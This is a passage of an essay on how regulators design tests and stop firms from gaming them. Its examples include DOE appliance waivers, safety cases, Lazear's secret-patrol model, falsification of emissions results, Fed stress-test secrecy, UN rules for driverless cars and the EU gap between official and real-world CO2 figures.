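A regulator can avoid this outcome by making an exception for the product that does not fit. EU type-approval law, for example, allows exemptions for new technologies that existing rules did not anticipate, if the manufacturer shows that they are at least as safe and clean. In the United States, anyone may ask the DOE to waive its test for a particular appliance. The department grants a waiver if the design makes the test impossible to run, or if the test would misrepresent the appliance's energy use so badly that it would give "materially inaccurate comparative data". The petition must include any alternative test that the petitioner knows of.

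On April 6, 2018, LG filed a petition covering three room air conditioners. A conventional air conditioner's compressor has only one speed, so on milder days it switches on and off, which wastes energy. LG's compressors slowed down instead. The official test gave them no credit for this because it measured efficiency only with the outdoor air at 95°F.

LG proposed tests at four outdoor temperatures: 95, 92, 87 and 82°F. It couldn't simply average the results, because every air conditioner works more efficiently in milder weather and its rivals' ratings came from the 95°F test alone. Its method therefore compares the machine with an imaginary single-speed one that performs equally well at 95°F:

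rating = efficiency at 95°F × (1 + advantage over the single-speed machine across the four temperatures)

Suppose a variable-speed machine and the single-speed machine both score 12 at 95°F, but over the four temperatures the variable-speed machine averages 15 and the single-speed machine averages 12.5. The variable-speed machine's advantage is 15 ÷ 12.5 − 1, or 20 percent, which raises its rating from 12 to 14.4. Only the benefit of variable speed raises the score, and buyers can compare the rating with those on other labels.

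The DOE looked at LG's marketing materials, did some modelling of its own, and granted an interim waiver 12 weeks after the petition. It then asked for public comments, all of which opposed LG, according to the decision in the Federal Register (2019). The Appliance Standards Awareness Project, a campaign group, agreed that the official test was poor but wanted the DOE to rewrite it for everyone, preferably so that the machine could respond to a changing need for cooling, as it does in a home. Friedrich, a rival manufacturer, questioned whether LG's hypothetical single-speed machine was typical of those on sale. Three Californian utilities objected that LG had submitted no data to justify its test conditions or weights. They pointed out that LG's models already met the minimum efficiency standard, so the official test was not keeping them off the market.

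The department checked LG's assumptions against its own tests and modelling, and found that they largely agreed. It also looked into the campaigners' more realistic test, but existing test chambers hold the temperature constant, so a test with a varying load would cost much more and might be harder to repeat. On May 8, 2019, thirteen months after the petition, the DOE granted the waiver with some changes to the procedure. By then LG had added a fourth model.

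LG had to test these models using the alternative procedure. Any manufacturer already selling a product with the same problem had two months to apply for a waiver, and those not yet selling one had to get a waiver first. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2020) gave Midea, a Chinese manufacturer, a waiver in May 2020.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2021), a final rule from March of that year, added provisions to the official test for measuring variable-speed machines over a representative period of use. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform Test Method for Measuring the Energy Consumption of Room Air Conditioners* has required manufacturers to base their claims on the amended test since September 27, 2021, almost three and a half years after LG's petition. The waiver let LG publish a more accurate figure for most of the time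 in between.

Such a waiver depends on someone examining the request. In 2020 the DOE adopted a rule that automatically gave a manufacturer an interim waiver if the department did not answer within 45 business days, so an overworked office could have let an applicant's own test take effect without checking it. Columbia Law School reports that the department abolished these automatic waivers in December 2021 because they risked weakening the efficiency standards.

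### The safety case

Some systems differ too much from one another for even a modified standard test. Their regulators may instead ask for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The applicant chooses the supporting evidence, which can include calculations, experiments, inspections and operating records. Some AI developers have borrowed the idea for their own safety frameworks.

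Britain requires safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations. In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that operators submit a safety case for each installation, and regulations in 1992 made this a legal duty.

The operator has to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident and show that it controls the risks. For a gas leak, it might estimate how often a joint fails, how quickly the detectors shut off the supply, whether a fire could reach the crew's refuge and how long the refuge would protect them. The answers depend on the layout of the platform, the age of the pipes and the pressure of the gas, so evidence from one platform may be of little use for another. The operator can't run the installation until the regulator has accepted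 the safety case, and must review the case thoroughly at least every five years. An independent verifier also examines the equipment that safety depends on.

A safety case depends on a thorough search for hazards, but an applicant who sets out to show that a system is safe can usually find evidence for it. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod only a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for decades, and that they had missed serious dangers.

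### Does review prevent selection?

Critics expect a firm that chooses its own test to pick one it will pass, as the applicant does in the persuasion model. Defenders of applicants' protocols reply that the firm can only propose a test. A competent reviewer will refuse an absurdly weak comparison or an endpoint that does not matter to patients, and registering the plan in advance prevents the firm from changing the endpoint if the results are disappointing.

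These safeguards deal well with changes made after the fact. If a company names one endpoint, registers it and reports the result, its chance of passing a useless drug stays near 2.5 percent instead of rising to 12. They do less about choices the company makes before it writes the plan. It can enrol the patients most likely to respond, or end the trial before a slow side effect appears, and still follow its protocol faithfully. The FDA accepts deliberately selecting such patients, which it calls "enrichment", if the company gives a scientific reason. The result may be correct for those patients and still mislead a doctor who treats others.

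The FDA also bases its answers mainly on information from the company, along with its own policies and public sources. It can rescind an agreement over false statements or omissions, but only if someone finds them. In LG's case, a rival, a campaign group and three utilities could all look for weaknesses in the proposed test. The FDA generally holds advisory committee discussions of protocols under special assessment in closed session, so a company's competitors don't get a similar chance to object. If they did, drug companies would probably be less willing to share their plans early.

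Review does not make results comparable either. Suppose two companies each test a new painkiller against a placebo. One enrols patients with severe pain and reports an average fall of 3 points on a ten-point scale, and the other enrols patients with moderate pain and reports a fall of 2. The FDA may have had good reasons to accept both protocols, but a doctor can't conclude that the first drug is stronger, because the patients were different. That comparison would take a trial that tests both drugs in the same patients. The DOE kept LG's ratings comparable by tying them to the 95°F test that every other room air conditioner had taken.

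## The case for varied tests and checks in use

Carmakers in the EU take a test that officials wrote, and drug companies design their own, but both know the test conditions well in advance. People who want tests to be varied, partly secret and backed by checks on products in use think this advance knowledge matters more than who wrote the test, because a firm that knows which conditions will count can neglect all the others.

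### When secrecy works

A regulator can make matters worse by hiding its questions, even though hiding them seems the obvious choice. The economist Edward Lazear found this in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), a working paper that became a journal article in 2006.

His example is a city with too few police to watch every road. Suppose, for illustration, that the city has 100 miles of road and each officer patrols one mile. A driver gains 1 from speeding on a mile and pays a fine of 5 if an officer catches her there. If the city posts 10 officers in secret, she has a 10 percent chance of meeting one on any mile. She expects to lose 0.5 in fines on each mile and gain 1, so she speeds everywhere. If the city announces where the officers are, she slows down on those 10 miles and speeds only on the other 90.

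With 30 officers in secret places, the expected fine is 1.5 per mile and she obeys the limit on all 100 miles. Announcing the patrols would then be a mistake, because she would obey on only 30. Secret patrols work when

fine × share of miles patrolled > gain from speeding

With a fine of 5 and a gain of 1, the city has to patrol more than 20 percent of the miles.

| Miles patrolled, of 100 | Expected fine per mile if patrols are secret | Miles where drivers obey, patrols secret | Miles where drivers obey, patrols announced |
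|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0 | 19 |
| 21 | 1.05 | 100 | 21 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 100 | 30 |

For a product, the conditions of use correspond to the miles. Imagine a machine that ought to work in 100 combinations of temperature, speed and load. Its maker saves €1 million for each combination it neglects, but loses €5 million for each neglected combination that a test reveals. An official test that always covers the same 10 combinations leads the firm to engineer for those 10. If the regulator switched to 10 secret ones and changed nothing else, the firm would stop engineering even for the original 10.

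The regulator could fix this by testing more than 20 combinations or by raising the penalty. At €12 million per failure, 10 secret tests are enough, because the firm expects to lose €1.2 million on each combination it neglects. A manufacturer that fails may lose approval for a whole model, which usually costs it far more than it saved by neglecting one condition. Secrecy may therefore work better for products than for motorists, if regulators do withdraw approvals.

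A regulator with a small budget can also keep only part of the test secret. Lazear mentions that on the July 4 weekend of 2004 the California Highway Patrol announced it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80, without saying where on the road the patrols would be. In the example above, the city could announce that all 10 officers will be somewhere on a particular 49 miles. The chance of meeting an officer on any one of those miles is just over 20 percent, so drivers obey on 49 miles instead of 10 or none. A regulator can publish a range of test conditions and draw the actual ones at random on the day. European on-road emissions tests, which take place in traffic within published limits, come close to this.

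Whether secret tests work better depends on how hard firms find it to comply. Lazear concludes that pupils who find learning hard do better when they know what is on the exam, while quick learners do better when they don't. The same holds for an industry in which some firms save 1 per condition by cutting corners and others save 3. With 30 secret tests and a fine of 5, the first group complies on every condition and the second on none. With 30 announced tests, both groups comply on only those 30 conditions. Secret tests then lead to more compliance in total only if more than 30 percent of firms are in the first group.

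The amount a regulator collects in fines is a poor guide to which policy works. With 10 secret patrols, the city catches the driver on 10 miles on average and collects 50 in fines, but deters nobody. With 10 announced patrols, it collects nothing but protects 10 miles.

The police officers in Lazear's model always see how fast a car is going, so they never fine a careful driver or miss a reckless one, but real testers make both kinds of mistake. A car with a defeat device can pass whenever its software detects a test, and randomising the test conditions won't help if the software can still detect that the car is in a laboratory.

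### When firms can fake the result

In *Test Design under Falsification* (2022), the economists Perez-Richet and Skreta ask what test a regulator should use if firms can secretly alter what it measures, with larger alterations costing more. Their main example is car emissions. They find that the best test has a pass mark stricter than the legal limit and, unless faking is very expensive, approves a few products that break the limit.

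The example below takes its cost curves and range of products from their illustrations, with cars and milligrams added. It has 500 car models, whose true emissions of a pollutant are spread evenly from 80 to 130 milligrams per kilometre. The legal limit is 100, so 200 models comply and 300 don't. Approval is worth 1 to the manufacturer. Faking a cut of 10 milligrams costs 0.65, a cut of 20 costs 0.87, and a cut of 30 costs 0.98. Faking a cut of more than about 33 milligrams costs more than approval is worth.

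If the regulator sets the pass mark at the legal limit, even the maker of the dirtiest model gains by faking a cut of 30 milligrams. All 500 models then pass, so the test doesn't separate compliant models from the rest. If the regulator lowers the pass mark to 80 milligrams, the compliant models still pass, because their makers gain by faking the difference. But about 133 models over the limit, those emitting between 100 and 113 milligrams, also pass.

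To keep those models out, the regulator gives their makers a reason to be honest. The maker of a model just over the limit would spend 0.87 on faking to gain 1, a profit of 0.13. If the regulator approves such a model 13 percent of the time when its maker shows its true emissions, faking is no more profitable than honesty. The chance of approval falls to 2.5 percent for a model at 110 milligrams and to zero at 113. On average, about 8 of the 300 dirty models pass, along with all 200 clean ones.

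The clean models pass because their makers fake a reading of 80. The regulator relies on this, and Perez-Richet and Skreta call it "productive falsification". The best test changes with the cost of faking:

| Cost of faking a 20 mg cut (approval is worth 1) | Dirty models that pass if the pass mark is the legal limit, of 300 | Clean models that pass the best test, of 200 | Dirty models that pass the best test, of 300 |
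|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 300 | 160 | 11 |
| 0.87 | 300 | 200 | 8 |
| 1.33 | 100 | 200 | 0 |

In the last row the regulator only has to set the pass mark at 90 and needs no lottery. The maker of a model just over the limit would have to fake a cut of slightly more than 10 milligrams, which costs slightly more than approval is worth. In the first row faking is so cheap that the regulator also has to reject a fifth of the clean models, to make faking less attractive to the makers of very dirty models.

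A transport ministry would be unlikely to randomly approve some cars that it knows are over the limit. Such a policy would also require a good estimate of what faking costs, and it would encourage honest firms to spend money on deception. It is practical, however, to set a pass mark with a safety margin and to make fraud more expensive, for instance through larger fines. In the model, a regulator always does at least as well when faking costs more. If faking was very cheap to begin with, raising its cost can also benefit manufacturers, because the regulator has more reason to believe a good result and approves more cars.

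If faking costs nothing, the test carries no information unless the regulator can detect the faking. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that detection helps most when faking is cheap. A regulator that can see how far a firm has distorted its result can discount the result accordingly, so the firm gains less from the distortion. One way to detect distortion is to measure the same car model on the road.

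### The quarrel over secret bank tests

The Federal Reserve kept part of its bank stress test secret for years, and its governors have argued in public over whether to end the secrecy. Governor Michael Barr, who worked at the Treasury during the first such test in 2009, recounts the history in a speech, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025). Regulators tested 19 institutions that year, and 10 had to raise a total of $75 billion. Nine of those 10 found private money within six months.

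Since 2020 the result has directly affected how much capital a bank must hold. The bank's "stress capital buffer" is the fall in its capital ratio during the imaginary recession plus a year's planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5 percent. A bank whose ratio falls from 12 to 9 percent, and whose planned dividends would take another half a point, gets a buffer of 3.5 percent.

Even then, banks knew a good deal about the test. The Federal Reserve described its models every year and phased in any material change over two years, but it withheld the details that would have let a bank calculate exactly how the models would treat each loan. Barr calls publishing those details "the equivalent of handing out the questions to the test in advance".

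Even without those details, he says, some banks bought "macro hedges" in the late 2010s. These were short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession extremely unlikely, and they reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn the price of renewing them would have soared, so the banks would have lost their protection when they needed it. The supervisors eventually stopped the practice.

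The macro hedges are mixed evidence on whether secrecy works. They show that banks will exploit whatever they know, which supports Barr's view. But they also show that secret models did not prevent gaming, because banks could predict the general shape of the scenario. Ordinary supervision dealt with the problem afterwards.

In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), Barr also expects banks to complain about the models that overstate their losses and stay quiet about those that understate them. If a model puts losses on office loans $1 billion too high and losses on credit cards $1 billion too low, the total is right. If the Federal Reserve then corrects only the error that banks complain about, the total is $1 billion too low. He also fears that banks will crowd into the assets that the models treat leniently and neglect their own risk models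 in favour of the official ones. A yearly round of public comment could also make the models slow to change. Barr says this happened before the financial crisis, when the stress tests of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac became formulaic and missed the growing risks.

The banks complained that they could neither check the test nor plan around it. Their trade associations sued the Board in December 2024 over its secrecy and asked for a chance to comment on the models and scenarios. Bowman (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, agreed with much of this. She said the test had produced unreasonable swings from year to year and gave banks no meaningful way to appeal, and that secrecy could leave capital requirements out of line with actual risks. According to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*,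 Stephen Miran, another governor, argued that the test itself had never gone through the rigorous testing that public comment would bring.

Lazear's model leaves out the kind of error that worries Bowman. Lazear's police never fine a driver who keeps to the limit, but a secret model can overestimate a careful bank's losses, and the bank can't show where the mistake is. The case for disclosing the model therefore depends on whether outsiders would find more errors than banks would find ways to game it, and nobody has measured either. According to Barr, the Board's proposal of October 2025 acknowledged that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate the effect.

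Barr said that if the Board had used its new credit, market and operational risk models in the 2024 or 2025 test, banks' projected capital ratios would have been about one percentage point higher, equal to roughly $115 billion of capital. The Board expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new revenue model relies partly on banks' own estimates, and banks would have a reason to make those estimates more optimistic.

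The Federal Reserve Board kept most of the old models for one more year while it read the comments (Federal Reserve, *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology*, 2026). In the June results, banks' total capital fell by less than in any test since 2020 (Campbell, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, 2026).

鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (in Chinese) reports that the final rules largely follow the proposals. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks instead of one, and the worse result will count, so a hedge against a single shock will help less. The two-year averaging starts in 2028, and the Board expects it to help cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half.

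The arithmetic supports that estimate. An average of two results changes each year by half the difference between the newest result and the one it replaces, so random swings shrink by half. But a real change in risk takes longer to show. If a bank takes on more risk and its projected loss increases from 3 points to 5, its buffer rises by only 1 point in the first year.

In December 2026 the trade associations told a federal court in Ohio that they were dropping their suit (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*). The Board can't easily change its mind now, because even if it stopped publishing its models, banks would still know the ones it had already published.

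Barr proposed instead to set the buffer by a general rule, at 2.5 percent for most banks and higher for those with large trading businesses, and to use the stress tests only to look for weaknesses. The legal argument for publishing the models would then disappear, and the Board could run several different scenarios a year. He admits that capital requirements would fit each bank less well. Christopher Appel of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, also wants the Federal Reserve to stop relying on the test to set capital.

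### How the UN plans to approve driverless cars

A fixed test would be especially weak for a car that drives itself. A track test might have a dummy pedestrian step out from the right while the car approaches at 40 km/h. A manufacturer could make its software handle that scene perfectly, but a buyer would still know little about how the car responds to a cyclist coming from the left at dusk.

On June 24, 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, and covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. A parallel Global Technical Regulation is for countries with different systems, such as the United States, where manufacturers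 certify their own cars.

The manufacturer must write a safety case, as an oil company does for a platform, and run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and handling risks throughout the vehicle's life. It must support its case with simulations, track tests and drives on real roads, and must monitor and report on the vehicles after sale, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The authority examines the firm's procedures as well as the vehicle.

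Each method makes up for a weakness in another. Ten car speeds, ten walking speeds, five levels of light and four kinds of weather give 2,000 versions of a single pedestrian crossing. A computer can simulate them all, but nobody could stage them all on a track. The manufacturer might repeat 20 of them with a real car. If the car stops in 12 metres in the simulation and 17 on the track, the other 1,980 results are unreliable until someone corrects the simulation. Driving on public roads turns up scenes that nobody thought to simulate. An audit covers what happens later, such as who decides whether a software update is safe to install.

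If an approval authority picks the 20 track tests itself, without notice, it does what Lazear's city does with its secret patrols. The manufacturer still produces most of the evidence, but it can't know which part the authority will check. The penalty for a mismatch would have to be large, since 20 out of 2,000 is only 1 percent.

In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who leads the university's research on safe autonomy, praised the rules for setting uniform performance requirements without favouring a technology. The rules are less uniform than the WLTP. Two manufacturers must meet the same requirement, but one may drive a million kilometres on motorways and the other may rely mostly on simulation, so their results can't be used to rank the cars. National rules may differ too. According to GlobalAutoRegs,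 one delegate at a UN meeting before the vote described a national regulation that builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions.

The rules do not take effect on adoption. Under the 1958 agreement, governments have six months to object to a new regulation, and a country that follows the Global Technical Regulation has to write it into its own law. Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, called the rules a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*). There is no record yet of how cars approved under the rules behave in traffic.

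### Luck, fairness and late warnings

A firm that doesn't know the test can't be sure that its product will pass, so it may delay a launch or spend money on margins it didn't need. Before 2020, large banks complained that an unpredictable test made them hold more capital and commit to smaller payouts to shareholders. Barr sees the extra capital as protection in a crisis, and he objects to a predictable test partly because he thinks banks will let that cushion shrink. Bowman counts the uncertainty as a cost, and that cost is probably the same extra capital.

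Varied tests also make results harder to compare. Suppose one product works in 80 percent of conditions and another works in 70 percent. If the regulator tests each in 10 conditions, drawn separately at random, the worse product scores higher about 22 percent of the time, and they tie another 18 percent of the time. With 100 conditions each, this would rarely happen, but the tests would cost ten times as much. The regulator could draw one set of conditions for every applicant, but the set would stay secret only until the first firm took the test. Public rankings of AI models on held-out tests have the same problem, since a developer whose model takes the test may learn something about the questions.

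Lawyers also object that a firm that fails a secret test may have no way to check whether the tester made a mistake. Lazear answered a similar complaint, that secret tax audits entrap people, by arguing that taxpayers know the odds and the fine beforehand and choose to take the risk. This is a good reply to a firm that cut corners, but not to one that complied and failed because the test was faulty. A regulator can meet part of the objection by publishing the range of conditions before the test and the exact ones afterwards, and by allowing appeals. It then has to keep writing new tests, which costs money and makes it harder to compare this year's products with last year's.

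A more serious drawback of in-use monitoring is that somebody has to use the product first. Suppose that human drivers cause one death per 100 million kilometres, and that a regulator approves 10,000 driverless cars that are twice as dangerous. If each car drives 15,000 kilometres a year, the regulator should expect three deaths in the first year instead of 1.5. Three deaths would be weak evidence of a problem, since a fleet as safe as human drivers would have three or more in about one year out of five. After four years, the regulator should expect 12 deaths instead of 6. That would be strong evidence, since a fleet as safe as human drivers would have 12 or more deaths only about 2 percent of the time. By then, the cars would have caused an expected six more deaths than human drivers would have over the same distance.

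Starting with a smaller fleet would change this less than one might hope. With 1,000 cars, deaths and evidence would both come a tenth as fast, and the regulator would still need about the same number of deaths to be sure. It can learn sooner from reports of minor collisions and emergency braking, which are far more common than deaths, as long as the cars that have many of them are also the ones that kill people.

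## Do fixed tests lose touch with real use? The fuel-economy record

Fuel use is much easier to monitor than fatal crashes, because every petrol car burns fuel on every trip. Some drivers have logged their fuel use online for years, and meters in new European cars now record it automatically. Researchers can therefore compare official and real CO2 emissions over more than two decades and across two tests, the NEDC and the WLTP that replaced it.

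The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) has published many of these comparisons. In its latest edition, from June 2026, Díaz and colleagues found that the gap grew greatly under the NEDC, shrank when the WLTP arrived, and has since grown again, though more slowly. Plug-in hybrids are an exception, because their gap was already very large in 2021 and has widened every year since.

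### Two records of real fuel use

The drivers' logs come from Spritmonitor.de, a free German website where people enter the distance they drive and the fuel they use. After cleaning the data, Díaz and colleagues had about 302,000 cars built between 2001 and 2024. The drivers are volunteers, and most own their cars. The sample contains no plug-in hybrids and only about 3,500 cars from 2024.

The meters record the total fuel a car has burnt and the total distance it has driven. If the owner agrees, a garage reads the meter when the car comes in for repair or maintenance. Some cars also send the data to the manufacturer wirelessly. Each litre of petrol per 100 km corresponds to 22.78 grams of CO2 per kilometre, so a car that uses 6.5 litres per 100 km emits 148 g/km. Díaz and colleagues started with 12.5 million meter records and ended with 7.8 million cars, because many records were incomplete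 and others were repeat readings of the same car.

That is about 30 percent of the cars with engines registered in the EU from 2021 to 2023, but the sample isn't random. New cars seldom need a garage, so it includes 42 percent of the cars registered in 2021 and only 13 percent of those from 2023. Wireless data are also more likely to come from expensive models. Díaz and colleagues correct for this by weighting each model by its share of registrations. The correction changes the average gap of combustion cars by less than one percentage point for 2021 and 2022, but lowers it from 22–23 percent to 19 percent for 2023.

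The two records also disagree. For combustion cars registered from 2021 to 2023, the gap is 11 to 12 percent in the drivers' logs and 18 to 19 percent in the meter data. Díaz and colleagues say the reasons are unclear but suspect company cars, which make up around 60 percent of new registrations in Europe and are rare on Spritmonitor. An earlier ICCT analysis found the gap was about 8 percentage points higher for company cars than for private ones. If that still holds, a fleet with 60 percent company cars should have a gap about 5 points higher than private cars alone (0.6 × 8), which would explain most of the difference.

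The meters probably give the better estimate of the gap today, but only the logs show how it has changed since 2001. The ICCT has revised its figures from one edition to the next, so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing which edition it comes from. The table covers combustion cars, including hybrids that can't be plugged in.

| Year of registration | Test | Drivers' logs, June 2026 edition | Earlier ICCT editions | Meters, June 2026 edition |
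|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | NEDC | 4% | | |
| 2016 | NEDC | about 37% | 42% (2017 edition) | |
| 2018 | NEDC | 30% | 33% (2024 edition) | |
| 2018 | WLTP | 8% | 8% (2024 edition) | |
| 2022 | WLTP | 11–12% | 14% (2024 edition) | 18% |
| 2023 | WLTP | 12% | | 19% |

### Fifteen years of the NEDC

A car with an official value of 150 g/km typically emitted about 156 g/km on the road in 2001 and about 205 g/km in 2016. The gap grew by more than two percentage points a year while the test stayed essentially the same.

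Several things could cause such a rise. Traffic might have become slower, or drivers might have made more use of air conditioning, which the test left out. Engineers might have chosen technologies that do better in the test than on the road. For example, an engine that switches off when the car stops saves more fuel in a test with a lot of idling than on a motorway. Firms might also have learned to exploit the test's loose rules.

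The economists Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, tried to separate these causes with records from Dutch fuel cards. Employees use these cards to buy fuel at their company's expense, so the records don't depend on volunteers who take an interest in fuel economy. Reynaert and Sallee found that the gap rose sharply after governments tightened their CO2 policies, and that it shifted fairly uniformly across cars. Drivers are unlikely to have suddenly changed their habits in the same years that carmakers came under pressure to reduce official values. Reynaert and Sallee attribute most of the rise to gaming, and estimate that about 65 percent of the measured improvement did not occur on the road.

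The German logs lead to a similar estimate. In the January 2024 edition of the ICCT's series, the official emissions of combustion and hybrid cars fell from 146 to 118 g/km between 2009 and 2022, after converting the newer values to the NEDC scale. Real emissions fell only from 172 to 162 g/km, so 64 percent of the official improvement did not occur in real driving. The two estimates cover different drivers, countries and years, so their close match is partly luck, but it makes a large error in either one less likely.

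However, the same figures imply that the gap was already about 18 percent in 2009, the year the EU adopted its CO2 targets, up from 4 percent in 2001. Even allowing for differences between editions, a good part of the rise came before the targets. Taxes based on official CO2 values may explain some of this early growth, since they also reward a low official figure. Drivers' habits and unrepresentative conditions may have contributed too, and fuel records alone are not enough to separate these causes. Gaming is a better explanation for the faster growth after 2009 than for the whole 37 percent.

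### Did buyers lose?

A buyer who believes an inflated fuel-economy claim spends more on petrol than she expected and may choose the wrong car. But Reynaert and Sallee point out that gaming also benefits her by lowering car prices. Real fuel savings cost money because they require better engines, lighter materials or smaller cars. A firm that meets its target by gaming avoids some of these costs, and competition forces it to pass part of the saving on to buyers. In their simulations of the car market, the lower prices outweighed the harm from misleading information, even for buyers who believed the official figures.

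This result covers only buyers, but the extra CO2 affects everyone. Suppose gaming leaves a buyer €300 better off after she has paid for the additional petrol, and her car emits 24 g/km more than a car that met the target honestly. Over 200,000 km, that comes to 4.8 tonnes of CO2. If a tonne does €50 of damage, the climate cost is €240 and society gains €60. If a tonne does €100 of damage, the cost is €480 and society loses €180. These numbers are invented, but they show that whether society gains depends on the value of avoiding a tonne of CO2, which the targets were supposed to settle.

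Gaming has much the same effect as a weaker target, but even people who think the EU's targets were too strict have reason to prefer that the EU weaken them openly. With openly weaker targets, buyers would have had the lower prices along with accurate labels, and firms that cut their real emissions would not have had to compete with firms that didn't.

### A new test, and a smaller gap

Cars registered in 2018 have official values under both tests. The gap between the drivers' logs and the official values was 30 percent under the NEDC and about 8 percent under the WLTP. The gap was smaller under the WLTP because its official values were about a fifth higher (1.30 ÷ 1.08 = 1.20), not because the cars had become cleaner. This is close to the factor of 1.21 that the ICCT used in 2024 to convert between the tests.

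So revising the test worked, at least for a time. In the logs, the gap then rose from 8 percent in 2018 to 12 percent in 2023, or about 0.8 points a year, and levelled off in 2024. In the meter data, it rose at a similar rate, by about 1.5 points between 2021 and 2023. This is much slower than under the NEDC, but three years of meter data, with little data for the last year, are not enough to tell whether the gap will keep growing.

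The gap varies widely between brands. In the meter data for 2021 to 2023, it is 9 percent for Toyota and 13 percent for Suzuki, but 26 percent for Renault and Fiat. If a Toyota and a Renault both have an official value of 120 g/km, and each has its brand's average gap, the Toyota emits about 131 g/km and the Renault about 151. A buyer who compares the official figures would think the two cars were equal. This weakens the main argument for an official test, that it makes products comparable. The difference between the brands doesn't prove that Renault games the test more than Toyota, because the data can't separate full hybrids, which Toyota sells in large numbers, from ordinary petrol cars, and the two brands' customers may drive differently.

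### Cuts on paper and cuts on the road

EU targets apply to official values, so a growing gap means the targets achieve less than governments intended. According to Díaz and colleagues, the official average for new cars fell 28 percent, from 147 g/km in 2018 to 106 in 2023. They estimate that real emissions fell 15 percent. Battery-electric cars, which count as zero in both sets of figures, explain almost all of the real reduction. Without them, official emissions fell 16 percent and real emissions only 1 percent.

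The 1 percent is probably too low. For cars registered before 2021, Díaz and colleagues estimate real emissions mainly from the drivers' logs. For later cars they use the meters, which show a gap 5 to 7 points larger. This switch makes emissions after 2020 look higher relative to earlier years. If the logs also understated the gap by 6 points in 2018, real emissions that year were about 5 percent higher than estimated, and the real cut by 2023 would be about 19 percent for all cars and about 5 percent without electric ones. Both figures are still far below the official cuts.

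Real emissions can also stay flat for reasons other than gaming. TNO (2025), a Dutch research organisation that analyses business drivers' fuel cards, found that average emissions from diesel cars had been rising since 2022, largely because the cars were getting heavier. The WLTP accounts for weight, so a heavier car should have a higher official value too. Weight can therefore explain why real emissions fail to fall, but it is a poor explanation for a widening gap between real and official emissions.

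### Plug-in hybrids and the battery nobody charged

The meters show that the gap for plug-in hybrids rose from 265 percent for cars registered in 2021 to 401 percent for those registered in 2023, so the newer cars emitted about five times their official value. Including plug-in hybrids raises the average gap for all cars with engines from 18 to 47 percent. It raises the gap for Volvo, which sells many plug-in hybrids, to 163 percent.

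Díaz and colleagues explain this mainly by the utility factor, which is much higher than the share of driving that owners actually do on electricity. The factor can also make the gap grow when neither the engine nor the driver changes, because the regulator reads it from a curve that rises with the car's electric range. LeRaffl's blog post *Good on Paper* (2026) gives the example of a car that emits almost nothing on its battery and 160 g/km on petrol. With an assumed electric share of 75 percent, its official value is 40 g/km. If its owners really drive 25 percent of the distance on electricity, it emits 120 g/km, a gap of 200 percent. The manufacturer then fits a larger battery, which raises the assumed share to 85 percent and lowers the official value to 24 g/km. If the owners charge no more than before, real emissions stay at 120 g/km and the gap doubles to 400 percent.

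Newer data are consistent with this pattern. In September 2026 the campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) analysed meter readings from 220,000 plug-in hybrids registered in 2024. T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reports that the cars' official emissions averaged 24 g/km, down from 28 a year earlier, while their real emissions rose from 138 to 145 g/km. T&E puts the gap at 500 percent of the official value, up from 386. These percentages make the deterioration look worse than it is because the official value is so small. In grams, the gap grew by 10 percent, from 110 to 121 g/km. Plug-in hybrids still emitted 14 percent less than conventional cars, which emitted 169 g/km.

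In Physics World's *Real world tests of hybrid cars show higher than expected emissions*, Patrick Plötz, who worked on an earlier study of real plug-in hybrids, blamed the higher emissions on infrequent charging. He also explained that the official utility factors came from driving data on conventional cars. Such data show how far people drive in a day, but not how often they would plug in a car that they could also fill with petrol. An employee with a company fuel card, for instance, has little reason to pay for electricity at home. Drivers decide how often to charge, but predicting this was the regulator's task, so the error is mostly one of test design.

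Manufacturers nevertheless benefit from the error, and they can design cars to benefit more without breaking the rules or manipulating the laboratory test. A bigger battery lowers the official value whether or not anyone charges it. Mercedes had the largest gap of the brands that Díaz and colleagues compared, rising from 329 percent for 2021 cars to 614 percent for 2023 cars. It also made more than 90 percent of the diesel plug-in hybrids registered in 2023, which had an average gap of 736 percent.

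The EU's fleet target for 2025 to 2029 is 93.6 g/km, adjusted for each manufacturer. LeRaffl gives the penalty as €95 for every g/km over the target, multiplied by the number of cars registered. If a tenth of a manufacturer's cars are plug-in hybrids, counting them at 145 g/km instead of 24 would raise its average by about 12 g/km. A manufacturer exactly at its target would then pay around €1,150 for every car registered, not only the plug-in hybrids.

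### The carmakers' objection

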